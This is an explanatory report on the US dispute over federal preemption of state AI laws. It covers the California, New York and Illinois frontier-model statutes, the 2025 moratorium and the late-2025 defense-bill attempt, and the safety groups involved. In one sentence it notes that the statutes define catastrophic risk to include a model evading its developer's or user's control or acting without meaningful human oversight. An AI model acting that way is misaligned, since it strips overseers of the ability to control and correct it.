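# AI safety groups that reject preemption of state AI laws without substantive federal safety rules

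## Preemption, state frontier laws and the groups in the dispute

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress has used it for aviation, medical devices, car exhaust and food labels, and since May 2025 members of Congress and the White House have tried several times to use it for artificial intelligence (AI). By July 2025, at least 40 states had already enacted more than 149 key laws on AI and its risks, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. The opponents of preemption include safety groups, meaning nonprofits and campaigns whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI. They object largely because states would give up the power to regulate AI, while the public would get either nothing in return or a federal law that only makes AI companies disclose what they do.

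These groups care most about three state laws, from California, New York and Illinois, because those laws apply to the companies that train the most capable models.

### How federal law overrides state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that a federal statute can override state law expressly or by implication. Implied preemption occurs, for instance, when a company could not obey both the state and the federal rule, or when Congress has regulated a field so fully that it has left no room for state law. LegiSource's *Federal Law as Law of the Land* explains that Congress limits the states only when it chooses to use its power, and that a federal agency can override state rules only within the authority Congress has given it.

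A president cannot preempt state law without Congress. The law firm Steptoe's *Executive Order on AI Federal Preemption or Federal Pressure* points out that an executive order is an instruction to the executive branch, and that only Congress can give it the effect of a statute. State laws must be consistent with the Constitution and federal statutes, whatever the White House directs. The Brennan Center adds that an order gives the Justice Department no new grounds to sue a state.

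Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, note that the Supreme Court does not let Congress simply forbid states to legislate. To preempt state law, Congress must create a federal scheme that regulates the conduct of private actors. The rule comes from *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 case about sports betting. It is less strict than it sounds, because in the same decision the Court approved of the 1978 statute that stopped states from regulating airline fares and routes, reasoning that it gave airlines a federal right to operate free of state rules. A ban on state AI laws might or might not pass on the same reasoning, and no court has ruled on one.

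How much authority a state loses depends on whether the federal law is a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress requires developers to test each new model once, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and one state also requires a second test by an outside laboratory. If the federal law is a floor, the state's rule remains in force and both tests are required. If it is a ceiling, no state can require more than the federal test, even though a company could easily obey both rules. A bare ban on state rules goes further, because it removes the state's test without requiring a federal one.

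A short Duke University guide to preemption clauses (2022) defines a floor as a preemption clause joined to a savings clause that spares stricter state laws. Other savings clauses preserve the right to sue under state common law. Congress can also add a sunset, a date on which the provision expires, so the state in the example would get its power back after some years.

Congress has replaced state laws with both strict and weak federal rules. When states began to write their own nutrition labels, Congress passed tough federal rules that states could enforce but not change. When Vermont required labels on genetically modified food in 2014, Congress replaced its law with what Fu and Phillips-Robins call a far weaker federal standard. They add that most experts saw no extra risk in such food, so the weaker rule may have been the better one. Congress compromised on car exhaust in 1967, overriding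 state rules but letting California seek a waiver. Fu and Phillips-Robins also find that Congress seldom preempts state laws without putting a federal rule in place, and seldom bars states from a whole policy area. This history supports the safety groups in asking for federal rules in return for preemption, but gives them less support in insisting that those rules be strict.

### Three state laws

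A disclosure-only law makes developers publish and report what they do about risk, without requiring a particular level of safety. A substantive safety rule sets a safety standard, for example by requiring adequate safeguards or banning the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A company that published an honest account of poor safeguards would comply with a disclosure-only law but break a substantive rule.

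California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and a heavily amended version in March 2026. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois.

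The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) reappear almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, including that of its affiliates. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents, but the main civil penalties do not apply to them.

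All three laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already public.

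| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Disclosure; the developer sets the standard |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disclosure |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Same | Same | Disclosure |
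| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Disclosure |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | No section of its own | Yes | Supports disclosure |
| Register with the state | No | Every two years | Every year | Disclosure |
| Hire an outside auditor | No | No | Every year, from 2028 | Checks disclosure and compliance |
| Refrain from releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | No | Removed in March 2026 | No | Substantive |
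| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit a year later | |

Each law centers on a safety framework in which a large developer describes, among other things, the thresholds it uses to decide that a model has dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses them, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. None of the statutes sets these thresholds or specifies the safeguards.

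The duty to follow the framework is the hardest one to classify. It governs conduct, since the state attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework. But the company writes the framework and may change it as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the duty falls narrowly on the disclosure side. The California Legislature wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and New York copied the sentence. Both statutes include it only as a statement of purpose, and no later section requires due care.

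New York's original RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it required a yearly outside audit. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, reports that the amendments removed both provisions and a section on whistleblowers, and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the retreat to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. The amendments also moved oversight to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and gave that office broad power to write rules, including further reporting requirements. California's law does not grant this power in similar form.

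Illinois restored the audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor, give it unredacted documents, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such mandate in the country and warns that few firms will combine audit experience with knowledge of AI safety. The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and must assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework's safeguards are good enough. Illinois also does not license or supervise the auditors, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes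 Federal* observes.

The fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies that would pay them. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Only each state's attorney general can seek the penalties, and neither New York nor Illinois lets injured people sue under its act.

All three statutes let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. Illinois extends this option to its whole act but requires the federal standard to include independent audits. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, describes California's version as a form of "cooperative AI federalism", in which a company can opt to comply with the federal standard instead, even if Congress has not preempted state law.

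The remaining duties therefore all require disclosure or support it. A California Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required audits, a means of shutting models down, and liability for catastrophic harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, likewise finds that the heaviest state frontier bills failed, while those close to what companies already did became law. This is awkward for the safety groups, which are asking Congress for substantive rules that no state has managed to keep in a frontier law.

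### The groups and their money

Two of the groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53 with Economic Security California Action. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, a Senate analysis of the bill, lists all three as its "source", the Californian term for a bill's sponsors. Encode, which began in 2020 as a student organization under Sneha Revanur, had earlier sponsored SB 1047. The Secure AI Project is a small policy group that works mainly on state bills about frontier developers.

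The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from several technologies, especially AI. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group that lobbies both parties. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which started in 2025 and works largely through advertising and the press.

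Other groups play a smaller part in the dispute. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, lobbies through its Action Fund, another sponsor of SB 1047. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and PauseAI US campaigns to halt training of the most powerful models. All of the state laws fall far short of what these two groups want.

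Federal tax law lets most nonprofits keep donors' names out of their public filings, so the public record of who funds these groups is incomplete, but some large gifts are known. Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015, and Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars on paper in 2021. The Center for AI Safety has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

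ARI has the clearest link to election money. In late 2025 Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, launched Public First, a network of political committees that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm in February 2026. Public First was formed to counter Leading the Future, a committee that supports candidates who want a single national framework. Leading the Future has more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others.

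Critics see a coordinated network behind these groups. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear-mongering to seek regulatory capture (rules that favor an incumbent), and blamed it for the rush of state bills. OpenAI, in its lawsuit with Musk, subpoenaed Encode and other nonprofits to find out whether Musk was backing them; Encode denied that he funded it. The groups' funding is a fair reason to scrutinize their claims, but the idea that they front for Anthropic fits poorly with their position on preemption. Tran reports that Anthropic was the only major developer to back SB 53 openly, and the model law it offered legislators at about that time was among the lightest of the nine frameworks that CSIS compared. A group following Anthropic's position in 2025 would have had little reason to insist on more than transparency.

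A better objection is that Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, a disclosure-only law in California, so it seems odd for safety groups to reject the same kind of law from Congress. But SB 53 left New York and Illinois free to shorten its deadlines and add an audit, and the same text enacted as a federal ceiling would have stopped them. SB 53 does preempt California's cities and counties. It overrides any local rule adopted since January 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois likewise reserves the subject to the state. The parallel is loose, since a city is unlikely to regulate frontier models, but it shows that sponsors of state safety laws have accepted preemption when the loss seemed small.

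### Four positions

Opponents of a given federal bill may agree on little else. Some hold that Congress should not preempt state AI law at all. In their view, federal law should only set a floor, so that a state could always require a second test of its own. They argue that the technology moves so fast that experiments in fifty legislatures are worth more than uniformity. This argument is weakest for frontier models. Fu and Phillips-Robins doubt that universal preemption is needed, but they still consider model development the strongest candidate for a single federal rule, because it is a national industry with large economies of scale.

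Other groups would accept preemption only if it came with strong enough substantive federal rules. After Newsom signed SB 53, Kleinman (2025), in *Michael Kleinman reacts to breakthrough AI safety legislation*, gave FLI's view that states would have no choice but to keep filling the void "unless and until there are strong federal AI safety standards". On this view, the state in the example could lose its second test if the federal test were a good one. The position depends largely on the meaning of "strong", which Kleinman did not define beyond saying that the standards should protect children, communities and jobs.

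One-to-one preemption is the condition that Congress override state laws only on the subjects the new federal law itself regulates. A federal law on testing, for example, would displace state laws on testing but not those on whistleblowers or incident reports. This prevents a narrow federal statute from displacing a broad range of state laws, but a weak federal testing rule could still replace a stronger state one. Someone can therefore support one-to-one preemption and also demand substantive federal rules.

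The remaining view is that a federal transparency law is worth accepting now, even if it preempts some state law. Fu and Phillips-Robins came close to this view in September 2025, when they suggested transparency as a fruitful place for federal regulation "and perhaps preemption" to begin, while allowing that state experiments might have value in the near term. Because the state frontier laws are about disclosure, a good federal copy would keep most of what they require and cover developers in all fifty states. But states would lose the power to pass something stronger later.

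The value of that power depends on how states would use it, and their record so far is mixed. New York repealed its ban on unreasonably risky releases before the law's January 2027 start date. Illinois made audits compulsory a little over nine months after California settled for disclosure without them.

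## The 2025 moratorium: a ban on state AI laws with no federal rules

House Republicans first proposed a moratorium on state AI regulation in May 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier AI law. It would have blocked many existing state AI laws, as well as the three frontier laws that states enacted later, without replacing them with federal rules. Safety groups opposed it alongside unions, musicians, child-safety campaigners, state attorneys general and a majority of Republican governors.

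### What the ban covered

The moratorium was a short passage in the Republicans' tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) would have barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years. States could still have passed such laws, but Senator Maria Cantwell (2025), in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, thought they were unlikely to pass laws they could not enforce. The same section would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its own computer systems with AI, but it required nothing of AI companies.

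The committee defined its terms broadly. "Automated decision system" meant any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making", so the term covered ordinary credit-scoring formulas.

States could still have enforced laws whose main purpose was to speed the adoption of AI. They could also have enforced generally applicable laws, which cover AI only as they cover everything else, if those laws treated AI like other systems that do a comparable job. A state could have punished a false advertisement whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, but could not have required chatbots to identify themselves as machines. However, the committee joined the exceptions with the word "and", so a court might have protected only laws that met every condition, which almost none would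 have.

The exception would not have protected state frontier AI laws. The California, New York and Illinois acts single out AI models and require documentation, which the committee listed among the duties that states could not impose on AI alone. Victims of a disaster could still have sued the developer for negligence, but no state could have required the developer to publish its safeguards beforehand.

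The ban's effect on existing laws was harder to predict. Haykel (2025) examined 16 of them in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a study for ARI. He judged that the ban would probably void six, including Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and an Illinois law on AI in hiring. He considered another eight uncertain, including New York's limits on addictive social media feeds for children and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers from imitation by AI. He thought only the remaining two, both about state agencies' use of AI, were fairly safe, though Cantwell listed one of them, from New Hampshire, as at risk. Haykel chose the laws as illustrations, so his tally does not show what share of all state AI laws the ban would have voided.

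### From the House to the 99–1 vote

The ban changed four times in less than seven weeks.

| Version | Length | States bound | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee, mid-May | 10 years | All | Laws that ease AI adoption; generally applicable laws |
| House, May 22 | 10 years | All | The same, plus provisions with criminal penalties |
| Senate Commerce Committee, June 5 | 10 years | Those taking federal broadband money | Laws that ease AI adoption; generally applicable laws, expressly including common law |
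| Senate, late June | 10 years | Those taking a share of a new $500 million fund | Largely the same |
| Blackburn–Cruz deal, June 29 | 5 years | Those taking a share of the new fund | Generally applicable laws, if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The bill faced a harder test in the Senate, where Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass by a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a part of such a bill that is not really about the budget. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, according to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), and Republicans held 53 seats.

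Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His text, which Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reprints, added $500 million to a $42 billion broadband program and denied further money from the program to any state that enforced AI laws. Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group that backed the ban, wrote that Cruz had rewritten it to make its effect on the budget "far more substantial". In Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor, called the new money "a fig leaf".

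The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, first approved this version and then asked for a rewrite, according to the Center for American Progress (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that by then Cruz had started calling the ban "voluntary" and a "temporary pause". He said it would bind only states that chose to take some of the new $500 million, which comes to about $10 million a state.

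Lawyers disputed how voluntary the moratorium was. In *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and Arnold (2025) found that a state that took any of the new money and later broke the ban, even by accident, could also lose its share of the original $42 billion. They thought companies could probably sue to block state laws without waiting for the Commerce Department to act. The Center for American Progress judged that the June 27 rewrite fixed nearly all of the funding problem, but Encode (2025) argued the next day that the old money was still at risk. If the ban was voluntary, it was a poor way to resolve conflicts between state laws, because a rich state such as California could turn down the money and keep its rules.

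Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the ban partly because of the ELVIS Act. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and add a clause listing child online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights to a person's voice and likeness as subjects of generally applicable law. But the clause protected only laws that addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" (quoted in Senate Commerce Committee, *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*). Arnold and Bullock (2025) concluded in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test because nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. ARI made the same objection.

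*The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the deal. R Street read the new wording as a clarification and expected the abuse to come from states, which would disguise AI rules as general laws. States might well have tried that. But R Street did not explain how a law written to deal with AI could avoid burdening AI more than other things, and on that point Arnold and Bullock's reading is better.

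The deal lasted about a day. Axios (2025) reported that opposition centered on the burden test, and Blackburn withdrew. On July 1 she joined Democrats on an amendment to remove the ban, which Andrews reported the Senate passed 99 to 1. Opposition to the ban was weaker than that margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once the deal had collapsed, and the House had passed a stricter ban six weeks earlier. Blackburn's change of mind settled the matter, and it stemmed from her concern for musicians and children and had little to do with catastrophic risk.

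### What the safety groups did, and why

ARI and Encode worked mainly through coalitions. Both signed a May 19 letter to House leaders from more than 140 organizations, including the American Federation of Musicians and Greenpeace (National Consumer Law Center, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws*, 2025). In early June, 260 state lawmakers from all fifty states (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent) wrote to Congress. They argued that states can respond to new problems faster than Congress, and that the ban would halt laws already in force. ARI and Encode helped organize that letter, according to Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*.

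ARI also helped run a petition to the Senate, supported by Encode, that gathered more than 60,000 signatures, according to *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025) by Common Sense Media, a child-safety group. Common Sense Media also published a poll in which 59 percent of voters opposed the ban, according to *One Big Beautiful Bill...banning state AI laws?!* by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Some of the poll's wording invited agreement, such as a statement that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". In late June Encode led another letter, with more than 140 child-safety and allied groups. FLI made a video advertisement against the ban and signed a further coalition letter on June 30.

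Most of the wider coalition wanted to protect people from harms that AI was already causing. The May letter is about biased decisions on jobs, housing and health care, sexual deepfakes, and chatbots that had encouraged children to hurt themselves. It mentions severe risks once, at the end of a list that starts with rent prices. Those risks are AI helping with cyberattacks on infrastructure and "the production of biological weapons".

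In what they published on the moratorium, the safety groups rarely raised their own concern, the danger of the technology itself. Adam Billen of Encode spoke of deepfake pornography and fraud. Haykel noted in one sentence that the ban would stop bills on frontier models, such as SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, then studied five other policy areas. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) came closest to arguing from that danger. Its *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025) objected that AI development was speeding up "with practically zero guardrails", and Jason Van Beek, who runs FLI's government work, complained that companies would be unprepared for foreseeable problems.

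This was probably a sensible strategy. The safety groups were small, and Transformer reported that one of them, the Center for AI Policy, closed for lack of money in the same week that the Alliance for Secure AI launched. Republicans who cared about children or country music were easier to recruit than Republicans who cared about rogue AI, although Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would not vote for "the development of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. But the strategy makes the victory weak evidence that Congress supports frontier regulation.

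Some opponents overstated the ban's effect. Negligence, fraud and civil-rights law would still have applied to AI companies, but the signers of the May letter called the ban a "total immunity provision" under which a company that deliberately built a harmful algorithm would be unaccountable. Van Beek said that "a nail salon in D.C. would have more rules to follow" than AI companies. The signers make a better argument a few lines later, warning that without transparency rules, regulators may not learn enough about an AI system to enforce the general laws that remain.

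### Refusal with a condition

At least one safety group, ARI, objected to this ban but not to preemption as such. *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*, which MacKenzie wrote for ARI, quotes the group's Brad Carson as saying in June 2025 that there was "room for a debate on preemption of a targeted set" of state AI laws if Congress passed a federal framework with it. Carson thought the moratorium was too broad and had "nothing to offer when it comes to federal governance". Haykel likewise wrote that preemption was "not necessarily harmful" and could spare small companies high compliance costs.

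ARI nonetheless signed a stricter statement three weeks later. In a June 25 letter to the Senate, included in Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), the coalition wrote that "there is no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable". The two statements can be reconciled, since a moratorium without federal rules could never meet Carson's condition. But the coalition ended the letter by asking for both federal protections and the freedom of states to lead, which is closer to the view that federal law should only be a floor. Many of the signers held that view, and the moratorium gave ARI no reason not to join them.

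Encode's position was less clear. It complained that Americans would lose state protections "with no federal safeguards to take their place", which suggests that safeguards might have changed its position, but it did not offer to accept preemption in exchange. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, most clearly tied his objection to the lack of a federal plan. In a newspaper article excerpted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, he wrote that without such a plan, the ban would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

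### The case for the ban

Supporters mostly objected to a patchwork of fifty sets of rules for products that companies sell nationwide. "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states," said Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican (Fortune, 2025). Cruz's side gathered endorsements in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that conflicting rules would hurt small businesses most, because they cannot afford to work out what each state requires. A network of startups called the patchwork "a complete barrier to entry". Several groups said it would make the United States lose its lead over China.

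States had passed fewer and narrower AI laws than this suggests. R Street wrote of more than 1,000 AI-related laws, but that was roughly the number of bills, and most bills fail. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 state AI laws passed in 2024. Many of them dealt with sexual imagery or political advertisements, or only set up a body to study AI. Only Colorado had a broad law with heavy duties for developers, and in August 2025 its legislature postponed the start date. None of the endorsements Cruz's committee collected cited two state laws that a company could not obey at the same time.

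Rules that differ without conflicting can still impose high costs on a company, and Fu and Phillips-Robins accept that conflicting laws on model development were a real possibility. For small firms, though, the cost comes from laws like Colorado's, which cover businesses that use AI to make decisions about housing, jobs or health care. The later frontier laws apply mainly to the largest developers. Concern for startups is therefore a reason to preempt laws like Colorado's, which safety groups care about least.

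The argument about China is hard to assess because none of the endorsements included an estimate of how much state laws were slowing American companies. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas agreed that the United States had to beat China but opposed the ban, saying the country could not win by sacrificing its people's health and safety.

A stronger argument for the ban was that it would give lawmakers time. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defended it as a way of "getting regulation right over getting it fast", and retailers hoped Congress would use the time to set national standards. Early rules can be hard to undo. But the history that Fu and Phillips-Robins recount suggests a ban would have made national standards less likely. Food companies and carmakers called for the federal rules on nutrition labels and car exhaust only once several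 states were considering their own. Both industries accepted federal rules because they feared state rules more, and a ten-year ban would have removed that fear before Congress had written any rules.

### Whether the ban was unprecedented

The moratorium was not quite unprecedented, although opponents often said it was because it replaced state law with nothing. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) points to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, in which Congress took airline fares and routes away from the states while also cutting back federal rules on them, because it had decided that competition would serve passengers better than state or federal regulation. Americans for Tax Reform cited another model, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which bars states from taxing internet access. That comparison does not support the idea of a "temporary pause", since Congress passed the tax ban in 1998 as a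 three-year measure and made it permanent in 2016.

According to Bullock, the moratorium was new because it was so broad. It would have overridden nearly every state rule aimed at AI, much as a ban on "regulating airplanes" would have voided whole sections of state codes. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 left states free to license pilots, zone the land around airports, and decide what airlines owe for damaged luggage. A comparable law for AI would have overridden only a few well-understood kinds of rule.

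The best precedent for the moratorium's breadth is the federal law on medical devices, which forbids states to set any requirement for a device that differs from the federal one. But the Food and Drug Administration regulates those devices under one of the most detailed regulatory systems in the country. The moratorium was as broad as the device law but came with even less federal regulation than the airline law kept, and Bullock found no earlier statute that combined the two.

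Bullock also doubts that anyone could have divided authority over AI well for the next ten years. Cities regulated electricity first, states took over much of that regulation from 1907, and Congress put interstate wholesale sales under federal authority in 1935, after alternating current had made long-distance transmission possible. A lawmaker in the 1880s could not have planned that division. The same reasoning should make safety groups cautious about detailed state rules, and Bullock grants that premature regulation can lock in mistakes.

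His argument is much weaker against a narrow ban. A moratorium on state frontier laws alone would have been about as specific as the airline act, and Bullock agrees that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development. Safety groups would need to contrast such a ban with the 1978 act in another way. Congress had decades of experience with airlines by then, and it deregulated fares and routes while federal safety rules for aircraft stayed in force.

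## The defense bill of late 2025 and the refusal to trade for whistleblower protection

House Republican leaders revived the ban on state AI laws in November 2025, four and a half months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. They wanted to put it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly bill that sets defense policy and authorizes military spending. They never published a text, and they gave up after about two weeks.

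### Why the defense bill

The NDAA is a must-pass bill, meaning Congress can hardly let it fail. Party leaders often attach unrelated measures to it, as StateScoop noted, because members who dislike an addition must either accept it or vote against the whole bill. In 2025, a vote against the bill was a vote against nearly $1 trillion in defense spending.

In the NDAA, supporters also no longer had to present the ban as a budget measure to satisfy the Byrd rule, but they needed more votes. Lima-Strong (2025) pointed out in *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws* that most Senate bills need 60 votes, so the ban would have to win over some Democrats. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the ban "a poison pill" and promised to block it.

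Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, confirmed the plan to Punchbowl News on November 17. Congressional leaders hoped to settle the defense bill before Thanksgiving, ten days later. MacKenzie's *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for ARI, reported that neither chamber had included preemption in the version it passed. Negotiators would therefore have had to add it at the last stage.

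President Trump made no direct public statement about the moratorium during the summer, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. On November 18 he called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and told Congress to put it in the NDAA or pass a separate bill. *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress* (Everett, 2025) reported that House leaders were acting at his request.

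### What the provision might have said

On December 2, two days before Congress expected to release the defense bill, the conservative news site The Daily Signal wrote that the exact language was still unknown. It cited an Axios report that Scalise and Senator Ted Cruz had been showing preemption text to colleagues. Lima-Strong could not say whether the new ban would last ten years or five, or whether it would again depend on federal money.

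Some of the people involved wanted more than a ban on state AI laws. A Punchbowl article, reprinted in The Tech Oversight Project's *Zombie AI Preemption Resurrects Despite Near-Universal Opposition* (2025), reported that some supporters thought the next attempt should spare more state laws or replace them with federal standards. Moderate Democrats and several conservative Republicans were open to preemption, but only if a federal standard came first. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reported that some proposals would have replaced state laws with a narrow set of federal standards. Trump said that a federal standard could protect children and prevent "censorship". None of this shows what a frontier developer would have had to do.

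Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress, did not believe a federal standard was coming. "What's happening right now is not a push for a federal standard," he told Tech Brew (*Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws*, 2025). He called it a push to ban states from acting at all. That was a fair description of the summer's moratorium, though it may have been unfair to some of the drafts in circulation, which their sponsors had not published.

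### Who objected

Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI joined more than 200 organizations in signing *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025), a letter dated November 19. Most of the signers were unions and consumer, civil-rights, parents' and environmental groups. They reused much of their May letter and again mentioned severe risks only once. They also wrote that "this preemption language" would bar cases that state attorneys general wanted to bring, although no preemption language was public.

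ARI had signed the coalition's letters in May and June but did not sign this one. It publicized letters from narrower groups instead:

- **State lawmakers.** MacKenzie, in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, announced a letter of November 24 with more than 290 signers from 43 states, though his breakdown by party (176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent) adds up to 280.
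- **Faith leaders.** A coalition called Word & Wisdom gathered 43 of them, including leaders from the National Association of Evangelicals, Mormon Women for Ethical Government and the Jewish Earth Alliance, as MacKenzie, in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, reported.
- **Whistleblowers.** The National Whistleblower Center, which supports people who report wrongdoing at work, led a letter of December 2.

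ARI had helped organize the summer's letter from state lawmakers. In its November and December announcements, ARI credited other groups with the faith and whistleblower letters and named no organizer for the lawmakers' letter, so its role may have been mostly publicity.

The lawmakers' letter in November had more signers than the one in June, but the number of Republicans fell from 130, half the total, to 103, a little over a third. Trump's endorsement of preemption six days before the letter may have deterred some Republicans, and the organizers also had little time to collect names.

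Other opponents acted without the safety groups. Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's attorney general, led a letter from 36 attorneys general of both parties, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025). They came from 32 states, three territories and the District of Columbia. The list in the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* includes Louisiana, Scalise's state. The attorneys general defended state laws on sexual deepfakes, rent-setting algorithms and spam calls, and asked Congress to work with the states on federal regulation. The AFL-CIO (2025), a federation of 64 unions with nearly 15 million members, wrote to every representative.

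### Haste, sequence and substance

Some of these objections were to the way House leaders were proceeding. Eric Gastfriend, ARI's executive director, called the plan "the worst kind of backroom politics". The dockworkers' union ILWU (2025) complained that Congress would be acting under severe time pressure and "outside any transparent debate". They had good grounds, since on December 1 Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said the proposal "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet" (S&P Global, 2025). But House leaders could have met this complaint by introducing the same ban as a separate bill and holding hearings, which would not have improved the ban itself.

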